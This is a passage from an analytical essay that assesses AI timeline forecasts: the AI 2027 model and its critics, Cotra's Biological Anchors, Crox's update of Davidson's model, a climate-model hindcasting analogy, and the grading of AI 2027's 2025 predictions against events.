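| Starting horizon | 7.5 to 30 minutes | 31 to 28 |
| Threshold | 250 to 20,000 working hours | 29 to 37 |

Changing inputs one at a time can hide how they interact. If the threshold is 20,000 hours, raising α from 0 to 20% cuts the wait from 73 months to 22, a much bigger effect than the table shows. The superexponential curve also makes the forecasters' disagreement look smaller. Lifland's threshold comes less than eight months after Jurkovic's on that curve, compared with 28 months on an exponential.

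titotal complained that the April model treated both α and the starting horizon as known exactly. The complaint about α was serious, because the authors gave no reason for choosing 10% and the result depends heavily on it. Lifland gave it a range in an update the following month. Fixing the starting horizon did less harm, as the authors said in their reply.

Small changes to a model's settings can also expose faults in its software. Epoch AI advises users of GATE, its model of the economic effects of AI automation, to alter the settings slightly when a result looks odd and see whether the output changes a lot.

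Absurd values can be just as revealing. A Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. Getting from there to 250 hours takes about 46 doublings, or about 206 months (17 years) on the exponential curve. On the superexponential curve it takes about 45 months, only 15 more than from 15 minutes, because that curve reaches infinity at T₀/α whatever the starting horizon. In the full model, which mixes both kinds of curve, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

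The authors reply that the test shouldn't change the starting horizon alone. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so if the horizon were much shorter, the current doubling time should be much longer. If the 10% rule is extended backwards, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years and the whole climb to 250 hours about 160 years, which is no longer absurd. Anyone who varies the starting horizon then also has to adjust the first doubling time to match. With that adjustment, halving the horizon to 7.5 minutes adds five months to the forecast instead of less than two, which is still modest.

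Mowshowitz thinks the nanosecond test showed that something was wrong with the model. He would have the acceleration start gradually, and only once horizons reach at least a few minutes. He also thinks the model had too little uncertainty in general, and that adding more would make both very slow and very fast outcomes more likely.

### Other curves through the same points

A close fit to past data is weak support for a curve if another curve fits equally well but predicts a very different future. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the forecast's superexponential curve, whose best fit had a first doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. The other speeds up more gently. The two nearly match over the years with data, but by 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

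titotal then drew six possible futures, without endorsing any of them. Each comes with a story about which data points to take seriously. The last two columns give the date on which each curve reaches the forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | Story behind it | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper superexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
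| AI 2027's superexponential | Jurkovic's inputs, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Faster exponential | The pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | All the data, with growth slowly speeding up | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve | Progress levels off at a ten-hour horizon | Never | Never |

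The authors liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. But if the data don't show which of these curves is right, the authors need other reasons for giving theirs so much weight. They offered several. One was that companies now release models sooner after training, which they took as support for faster growth. titotal showed that if the older models had existed for months before their release, the true trend was slower than the release dates suggest, and the authors dropped the argument.

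Their main argument is that if an AI eventually outperforms people at coding tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite, because there will be no limit to the length of task it can complete. A trend can only reach infinity with a finite amount of effective compute if it grows faster than exponentially. METR had made much the same point in its original paper on time horizons. titotal objected that an infinite horizon would mean completing tasks that take a person forever, and that even a thousand-year task would require an extremely powerful AI.

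Part of this dispute is about definitions. The authors measure an AI against people doing the same task and let it use more time and computation on longer tasks, so an AI that keeps beating people as tasks get longer has an infinite horizon. titotal means the difficulty of the task itself. Under the authors' definition, the argument is persuasive about where the trend ends up, although they allow that the final horizon might be enormous but finite. It is much less informative about when growth becomes faster than exponential. If that happened only after horizons reached several months, the trend would reach Jurkovic's threshold no sooner than a plain exponential would.

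The other argument is that long projects use the same few abilities again and again, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these should improve at many long tasks at once, and going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks should be easier than going from one hour to two. titotal doubts this for language models, which learn from examples, because the world has far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. Mowshowitz accepts the argument, because he thinks someone who can reliably sustain a project for a year has already solved most of what makes a ten-year project hard.

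Lifland tested the shape of the curve against his own intuitions by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, before working out what α the estimates implied. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks gave an α of about 7%. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 30%. His estimates therefore imply that the acceleration should start gently and get stronger, but the model holds α constant. He kept it constant because he found no better option that was equally simple. He now thinks he should have given superexponential growth more weight than the original 45%.

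### How much can rest on judgement?

Lifland's estimates of α show how many of the model's numbers came from people's intuitions. titotal argues that a model needs either strong theory behind it or a good record against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that this one had neither. titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty and warns against choices that would turn out very badly if the forecast were wrong, but doesn't offer a replacement model.

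The authors accept that advice but say it can't replace a forecast. There are no data on AI systems far more capable than today's, so anyone who predicts when they will arrive has to guess. A forecaster who leaves a factor out of the model still has to correct for it by intuition, where nobody else can see it. Like Mowshowitz, Lifland points out that people have to make decisions anyway. Someone who enrols at law school, which is expensive now and pays off over decades, is acting as if AGI were probably far off. The authors also point out that critics could find the errors only because the model was public. They have since added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

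Another reply to titotal, *The practical value of flawed models*, adds that people who are extremely uncertain should allow for a real chance of AGI within our lifetimes. It argues that titotal's critique is aimed at the few people who may be overreacting, when far more are doing nothing.

Two commenters on titotal's critique answered the claim that a flawed model is better than none. One cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that helped justify European austerity in the 2010s and became much less convincing after other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error. The other, Gregory Lewis, suggested that people who want to use rough models should consult a wide range of them, including some in which progress stalls, and give very little weight to the AI 2027 model.

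The authors are right that judgement is unavoidable, but simulating thousands of futures from those judgements doesn't necessarily add much to them. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's preferred version of the model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he set his overall median at 2030 because he expected the model to have unknown flaws and omissions. He now considers 2030 the better estimate. His distrust of the model seems to have made his forecast more accurate by over a year, though neither date has been tested yet.

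The authors kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. A 30% chance does count as serious, but the conclusion held mainly because it was vague enough to fit both 55% and 30%. On the day the critique appeared, Lifland commented that it wouldn't significantly move the overall median, but he later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would.

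Mowshowitz also thinks the basic picture holds up and only the timing is in doubt, although he expects slower progress than the model predicts. He accuses titotal of holding a forecast about AI to the standards of physics. He would prefer something like the simpler version of the model, with uncertainty about how strong the acceleration is and when it starts, and would use the detailed list of later delays only to inform his intuition. He is more worried than titotal about how Jurkovic and Lifland chose their thresholds. These differ by a factor of about 80 in the simpler version, yet in the more complex version both chose the same intermediate threshold of half a month, and he wants to know how those choices fit together.

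### The model that replaced it

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner published the AI Futures Model, a new model that predicts when AI will automate coding and how fast progress will be afterwards. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it.

The new model first estimates when an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff, will arrive. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute this would take, then simulates how quickly a company could accumulate that much. Growth in computing power and staff can slow down in the simulation, which the simple trend doesn't account for, while AI's help with research can speed up progress. After that, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. Once AI matches the best human researchers at this too, it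 can do all the research itself. Whether progress then accelerates depends mainly on whether the AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, and in others the acceleration dies down until more computing power becomes available.

Several changes to the model directly address the critique. It no longer uses RE-Bench. The simulation starts in 2012, so every run includes a hindcast, and estimates of past research speed-ups guided the choice of its structure and inputs. That makes the model more believable, but a good match with those estimates is no longer an independent test. Visitors to a website can change the inputs and see the resulting paths. α is now uncertain, with a median of 8%, and the model includes diminishing returns to research.

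The new model's median for full automation of coding is about three to five years later than the old one's. The authors say most of this came from modelling AI's effect on research better, and that these improvements changed their views more than new evidence about AI did. If better equations can shift the median by several years with much the same evidence, the old model's stated range of dates left out a large source of error, and the new one's may too. Lifland again sets his own median later than the model's, partly for this reason.

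Much of what titotal objected to remains in the new model. Its developers say that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. It still uses the same superexponential formula, although the formula now runs on effective compute instead of months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, counts 33 parameters in the model. One of them, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, can by itself move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can pin this parameter down, because time horizons are too poorly defined.

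Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do and assumes that the people doing the rest are always the bottleneck. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, human effort goes 1/(1 − f) times as far. Kwa guesses that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2 times. At 99%, the speed-up would be 100 times. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

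Kwa also ran a sensitivity analysis, varying each parameter while drawing the others at random from their ranges. The two that mattered most were how quickly better algorithms become harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. He found that both would have to be unfavourable to push the date past 2036, and he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers by then unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong claim for a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up, with parameters he calls educated guesses. The model is also based on the AI Futures Model, so the two models' forecasts aren't independent. Kwa would like to test his model on data from before 2026, but thinks he probably can't, because AI was automating very little AI research before 2025.

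## Separating wrong inputs from wrong structure

Once part of a forecast's period has passed, anyone can rerun the model with the true values of its inputs. If the forecast becomes more accurate, the model's structure was probably reasonable and its original inputs were wrong. If the original inputs were right and the forecast was still wrong, the error is in the structure.

Climate scientists have tried a version of this on many old models at once. A climate model calculates warming from greenhouse gas levels, but the modeller also has to guess how much gas people will emit. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, points out that some modellers assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2020, which would have given the wrong temperature even with perfect physics.

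*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten agreed with the warming that followed. The paper then compared projected and observed warming per unit of "forcing", the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, so that a wrong guess about emissions no longer counted against a model. On this measure, 14 of the 17 agreed with observations.

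One projection that improved was NASA's famous one from 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, particularly because the modellers expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (industrial gases such as CFCs). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the projection overestimated warming per unit of forcing by only about 21%, and Hausfather and colleagues found it consistent with observations on that measure.

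The correction made some other projections look worse, so it can also reveal models that were right by luck. Several modellers in the 1970s ignored the heat that oceans slowly absorb, which made their models too sensitive. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 after the correction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average score was 0.69 with and without the correction.

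The test is weaker for AI models, because there is no observed arrival date to compare with a corrected forecast. Wrong inputs are also harder to excuse. Climate modellers don't claim to know what people will emit, whereas Cotra and Davidson had to predict spending and algorithmic progress to get a date. Their account of how AI develops might still be right once those predictions are corrected, but the dates they published were calculated from the wrong inputs.

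### How Biological Anchors reached its date

Cotra's calculation starts with an estimate of the brain's computing power, which Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing does perhaps one FLOP of work, so the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. After comparing some natural and engineered systems, Cotra assumed that AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain and so would need 10¹⁶ FLOP a second to run.

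Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. Cotra assumed that it would have 10¹⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), about 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. She estimated from trends in existing systems that training it would take 10³⁰ FLOP multiplied by a "horizon" in seconds. The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse, and it has little to do with METR's time horizon. It might be seconds for an AI learning to write sentences and years for one learning to run a company.

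Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges for it and added three other ways of estimating the requirement. The table's figures come from Epoch AI's guide, on which Cotra gave detailed feedback.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
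| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all these estimates are far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, roughly the rate of a nematode worm's nervous system. Alexander's later essay gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP for this anchor, but his 2022 account and Epoch AI's guide both give 10⁴¹, so the higher figure is probably a mistake.

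Next Cotra estimated when someone could afford the training. The medium-horizon requirement was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumed that the price would halve every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by then, which would pay for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. If they halved it every two and a half years, the 2025 run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is short of the requirement by a factor of about 2 × 10⁷, or 7.3 orders of magnitude.

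Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, which is a factor of 1.41 a year. Cheaper computation and better algorithms each add a factor of 1.32 a year. Together, the three multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. At that rate, 7.3 orders of magnitude take just under 19 years. Cotra also capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, which pushes this anchor's date slightly later, to the mid-2040s.

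Cotra did this for the whole range of requirements and combined the answers using the weights, which gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The requirement still hasn't been observed, so the test can check only the growth rates.

### Assumed and observed growth

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI later measured 10.7-fold growth. They were close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong about algorithmic efficiency, which grew about 3.0-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

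Alexander's rough figure for the gap is 12 orders of magnitude, which would run from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵. Growth of 3.6-fold a year covers 0.56 orders of magnitude annually (log₁₀ 3.6) and closes the gap in about 22 years. Growth of 10.7-fold covers 1.03 and closes it in about 12. Counting from 2020, the faster growth moves the date from 2042 to 2032.

John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in February 2025, found a larger error. He put growth in the original interactive model at about 2.5-fold a year and observed growth at about 12-fold. His observed figure is nearly the same as Alexander's. Both use Epoch AI's figure of threefold algorithmic progress, but Alexander puts growth in training compute at 3.6-fold a year and Crox puts it at four- to fivefold.

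The assumed figures differ more. Crox used the settings of one model, Davidson's, while Alexander gives a single figure for Cotra and Davidson together. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, as above, but she expected spending to grow much faster before then. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the observed growth in training computation alone. Both uses of 3.6 could be correct, but the number would be easy to copy into the wrong place.

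How much of the error comes from underestimating algorithmic progress depends on which starting figure is used. The table shows how long it takes to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude after correcting one input or both. It assumes algorithmic progress of 1.3 in both original forecasts and 3.0 in reality.

| Correction | Alexander's figures | Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 years | 30 years |
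| Algorithms only | 13 years | 16 years |
| Training computation only | 18 years | 17 years |
| Both | 12 years | 11 years |

If Alexander's figures are right, correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress removes almost all of the forecast's error, which supports his claim that one bad number ruined the forecast. But by Crox's figures, the modellers underestimated the growth in training computation almost as badly.

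The corrected dates also assume that growth continues at the recent rate. If training computation grew 3.6-fold a year for 12 years from GPT-3's level, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Crox expects energy supplies to become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP, and chips and data at around 10³⁰. So the corrected calculation uses observed growth only for the first few years, and the rest is a new forecast.

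### Where the 30% came from

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study. In a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, she describes how Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match the 2012 score of AlexNet, an early success of deep learning. The 2019 system needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, so the requirement halved roughly every 16 months.

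Halving every 16 months means a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered this further, to a halving every two to three years, because researchers had worked directly on that image test, while nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the difference between 30% and 200% came from the study and the rest from her adjustment.

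Alexander explains that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster or slower depending on the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, with few big efficiency gains left to find, while tasks at the limit of what AI can do leave much more room for improvement. Cotra had expected slower progress on the harder tasks, but progress on them was faster.

Paul Christiano gave a chess example in the debate over her report that shows why the choice of task matters so much. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the winner's costs more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks far more important for that goal. Matching AlexNet's 2012 score is a similar goal. But if the goal is to play chess as well as the best programs of 2015, software matters far more, because the old programs can't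 reach that level with any realistic amount of hardware.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on the other three main parts. A critic who writes as nostalgebraist noticed this and warned that a complicated-looking model can depend on one or two rough guesses. His criticism focused mainly on Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing power, and he mentioned algorithms only briefly.

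Alexander himself had missed the problem in 2022. He put Hernandez and Brown's faster rate of algorithmic progress into Cotra's spreadsheet, but he also made computation get cheaper more slowly, lowered the limit on spending and changed the weights of the anchors. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. Some had pushed the date earlier and others later, so he couldn't see how much the algorithms mattered. Anyone replacing a model's inputs should therefore change them one at a time as well as all together.

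Even the threefold figure is an estimate, and much less certain than a temperature record. Crox notes that algorithmic efficiency is far harder to measure than computation. Some critics think Epoch AI's method gives too high a figure because it confuses running existing systems with less computation with making larger systems more capable. Crox used 1.5 instead of 3 in his slowest scenario.

### What Crox changed in Davidson's model

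Crox's 2030 date for Davidson's model did not come from Epoch AI's growth rates alone.

The original interactive model predicted that AI would automate the whole economy in about 2040. Updating it with the observed growth alone moved that date to late 2034. Crox also changed the assumption about how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could already automate. His central estimate was 2.5% of tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%, and this sharply reduced the computation needed to automate everything.

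Crox estimated that the best systems of 2024 had used the equivalent of about 10²⁷ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Davidson's central guess was that going from 1% of tasks to all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. A system that can already do 2.5% needs less than that, so Crox put the requirement for full automation at about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The original setting was 10³⁶, about 5,000 times higher.

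| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Observed growth | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then slowed the growth rates, because training runs would soon cost more than companies were likely to pay. This gave him his headline figure of around 2030. For these last scenarios he used spreadsheets that left out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation. So the 2030 estimate comes from both new inputs and a partly different structure.

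The 2.5% is a judgement based on some evidence. The best systems of late 2024 matched researchers working for about four hours on METR's research-engineering tasks, and AI researchers in interviews expected automation to begin with software engineering. But doing well on test tasks doesn't show what share of research an AI can take over. Crox acknowledges that the true share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%, and either figure would change the forecast substantially.

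Crox reached 2030 partly by replacing a requirement from Cotra's anchors with a lower one inferred from what AI could already do. This weakens Alexander's case that the anchors were roughly right and only the growth rates were wrong. If the lower requirement is right, the anchors were much too high. If the original requirement is right, observed growth gives the mid-2030s, which is still a big improvement on 2040 but isn't the date Alexander presents as the model's success.

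### Could the method have worked?

Besides the date, Alexander defends the method on the grounds that companies built enormous data centres, roughly as Cotra's spending forecast implied, and that progress stayed smooth enough to measure. Her strangest anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest nearly cancelled out. If she had used only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, her date would barely have changed. He admits that this could be good design or luck.

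Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the method couldn't work even with good data. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, with human-level AI arriving around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008. Putting the correct date into Moravec's model makes its forecast slightly worse, because human-level AI then arrives in 2008. The model's structure must have been wrong, since its main input was almost perfect.

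Cotra's model corrects one obvious fault in Moravec's, which left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thinks a more basic problem remains. He argues that the arrival date depends on the available computing power, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate the first but know almost nothing about the third, and ignorance of any one makes the predicted date unreliable.

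Yudkowsky also objects to using the brain as a guide at all. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, and he says they use computation in completely different ways too. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take watts seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more of them and showed insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thought computation came close to meeting that standard and was useful as one tool among several.

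I find Karnofsky's reply persuasive as a reason to look at computation, but it doesn't tell anyone how much computation human-level AI needs.

 

Yudkowsky also tested the model against the past. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, they became around 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have been able to match any AI of 2021 if given 50 times the computation, an implication he considered absurd. Mark Xu, who defended the model, answered that each method benefits from extra computation only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point. A defender could also avoid the objection by changing the input for algorithmic progress. If efficiency tripled every year, it would grow by a factor of 14 million over the same 15 years, and it is hard to check whether that much extra computation would have been enough.

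A critic who replied to Alexander's retrospective compares Cotra's report to a quick estimate made by multiplying several rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This method works when the guesser knows roughly what each number should be. The critic thinks nobody knew this for Cotra's inputs, and that averaging several anchors only hid the problem.

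This explains the danger of the anchors better than it explains the error Alexander found. Cotra's yearly growth rate for algorithms was wrong by a factor of 2.3, which compounds to a factor of more than 20,000 over 12 years. A model built on compound growth therefore needs wide ranges for its growth rates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra for using single values for the main ones. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as Alexander's contemporaries now expect, so its central date was too late and its stated uncertainty was too small.

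Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and opinion has moved towards his view. But he didn't give a full set of probabilities, and he expected new kinds of AI to bring the date forward. Alexander attributes the speed-up to the existing approach. The critic counts reasoning models as the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant, but Alexander doesn't. On Alexander's reading, Yudkowsky was right about the direction, but his reason for it hasn't yet proved correct. His case is then similar to that of the climate modellers whose errors cancelled.

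### Did the date come first?

A less charitable explanation is that Cotra's inputs were bound to produce an acceptable date. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's Law", a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report put it 32 years away, in 2052. According to Astral Codex Ten, Moravec's forecast was 22 years ahead and one by the writer Vernor Vinge was 30, though Vinge may have been joking. When the researcher Matthew Barnett fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts, it didn't match the law well. The match improved after he removed every forecast beyond 2100, a choice he admitted was arbitrary.

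A commenter on Alexander's retrospective at Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's answer in advance. In the commenter's view, if she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have changed something else to keep the date reasonable-sounding, without meaning to deceive anyone. The commenter noted that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she moved in the same direction as general opinion, and that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

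Someone in the thread, apparently Alexander, replied that Cotra had little freedom because only one usable study existed. The commenter answered that in her later update she made about five changes that brought the date forward, none of them simply a higher figure for algorithms, so in 2020 she could already have reached an earlier date.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra wrote that the model's 2020 results were roughly close to her overall view at the time. We would expect this whether the model had shaped her view or her view had shaped the model. Her adjustments don't settle which happened, because they moved the date in both directions. She assumed slower algorithmic progress, which made the date later, but also assumed that the price of computation would fall faster than it recently had, which made the date earlier.

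The studies available in 2020 make an honest mistake the more likely explanation for the error in this input. Besides the 16 months from Hernandez and Brown, Cotra considered a 13-month halving time for a type of mathematical software and a range of 13 to 36 months from an older survey of six fields. Threefold progress a year means halving in less than eight months. None of her sources reported progress that fast, so she could have missed it without any social pressure. Pressure could still have influenced how she weighted the anchors, where she had much more freedom.

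### What a correction can prove

Crox's exercise shows that Davidson's equations give a date before the 2040s when the growth rates are higher. The size of the change shows how much those rates matter, which is useful to anyone who wants to improve the model.

Agreement with a date in the early 2030s doesn't show that the equations are correct. Substituting observed growth alone moved the date to late 2034, and lowering the requirement alone moved it to 2032. Since two different corrections give similar dates, we can't tell from that agreement which original assumption was wrong. Current opinion isn't an independent check either, because many of the people who hold it have seen the same Epoch AI trends that Crox used.

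Hindsight also makes it easy to choose only the corrections that help. An analyst who knows which answer people now believe can correct one or two inputs, get that answer, and stop. A fairer test would set the list of inputs and the data source in advance, replace every input that someone has measured, and report even the replacements that make the result worse. Hausfather and colleagues found the climate models that had been accurate by luck because they applied the same correction to all 17 projections.

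For AI, the missing evidence has to come from checking predictions along the way. In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate about 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027. If effective compute grows as he expects but the share of tasks stays far below those figures, correcting the growth rates won't fix the model, because the link it assumes between compute and ability will be wrong. If the shares rise on schedule, that link will have correctly predicted data that Crox couldn't have fitted it to, provided someone finds a reliable way to measure the shares.

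## Grading a scenario against events

Readers can now compare AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and the first half of 2026 with what happened. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed the scenario depicted. The individual results behind that figure range from below 20% to above 100%, so the estimate depends a good deal on which claims they counted and how they combined them.

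### Turning claims into a pace

A grader can work through a scenario like this:

1. List every claim that has come due and write a resolution rule for each before looking up the results.
2. Find each outcome and note where the figure came from.
3. For each numerical claim, calculate a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicted. A value of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.
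4. Group related claims, because five claims about data centres are not five separate tests.
5. Average within each group, then across the groups, and publish the individual results too.
6. List the claims that nobody could grade, with reasons.

A simple example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI systems fix real bugs in open-source software. AI 2027 depicted the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. That is a gain of 2.5 points, about 0.2 times the 13 points depicted. OpenAI no longer considers the test a good measure of the best systems, partly because some of its problems are faulty.

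That calculation assumes steady progress, but a longer period gives a similar answer. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, a gain of nine points in about nine months. In the scenario, the score rose 13 points in about three months, or 4.3 a month, so real progress was again about 0.2 times as fast.

Once a target is reached, the multiplier is the time the scenario allowed divided by the actual time. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the multiplier is 2/6, or 0.33.

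The dates are given only to the month, which is too coarse for a precise multiplier. Counting from 1 April, June is two to three months away and October is six to seven, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.50. Lifland later gave the authors' figure as 44% in a comment thread at Second Thoughts, a blog whose writer had assessed AI 2027.

### The February 2026 grades

The table lists the main results. The SWE-bench figure comes from the calculation above. The revenue figure of about 116% follows from the 44% figure for valuation and Lifland's statement that the two averaged 80%.

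| Claim | What happened by the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025 | 0.2 |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI got there in October | 0.44 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | 1.16 |
| Growth in 80% time horizons | Depends on which forecast curve counts | 1.04 or 0.66 |
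| AI's speed-up of software research | Far behind, by the authors' own estimate | 0.17 |
| Growth in computing power | Mostly on schedule | |

One possible exception within compute is the size of training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a training run substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies no longer disclose how much compute they use.

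Lifland and Kokotajlo sorted the claims into categories and averaged the categories in several ways, with results between 58% and 66%. When they counted every claim equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 claims concern compute. If all seven were exactly on schedule, and the other eight fell into four categories of two, all progressing at half speed, the mean over claims would be (7 × 100% + 8 × 50%)/15, or 73%. The mean over the five categories would be (100% + 4 × 50%)/5, or 60%.

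The authors prefer the lower figure because they are less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it. Cotra's record supports this reasoning, since she forecast spending well but still got a date that looks far too late. Their choice also makes their own forecast look worse, so it is hard to call self-serving.

The range of 58% to 66% covers only the different ways of averaging, not the uncertainty from having so few categories with such different results. If SWE-bench represents benchmarks, its result and those for money (0.80), research speed (0.17) and time horizons (1.04) average 0.55, with a standard error (the typical error of such an average) of about 0.2. The 65% figure is therefore far from accurate to within a few points.

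### Revenue, research speed and time horizons

AI 2027's clearest numerical success is its revenue forecast, and revenue kept growing after the February grading. Kokotajlo argued on the blog Second Thoughts that this matters because revenue is fairly directly related to what AI can do in the real world. The blog's writer agreed that the roughly $60 billion a year OpenAI and Anthropic together take in is enormous for such a young technology. But he thought it was small given the systems' benchmark scores, which could mean that the scores overstate how useful the systems are.

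Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection. A company can sell more of the same kind of AI without getting closer to replacing its programmers, and competition can hold down revenue while AI becomes more capable. Revenue is therefore a fair test of AI 2027's revenue prediction, but a weaker guide to how close AI is to automating research.

A chart in the scenario gives the leading company's 2026 revenue as $35 billion, while Lifland and Kokotajlo's February post gives $55 billion. The $35 billion is a total for the year, and the $55 billion is an annualised rate, meaning recent income scaled up to twelve months. The two are roughly consistent, since a company whose annualised revenue grew steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion over the year would take in about $33 billion. A grader who compared an annualised rate with the $35 billion target would count the target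 as met months too early.

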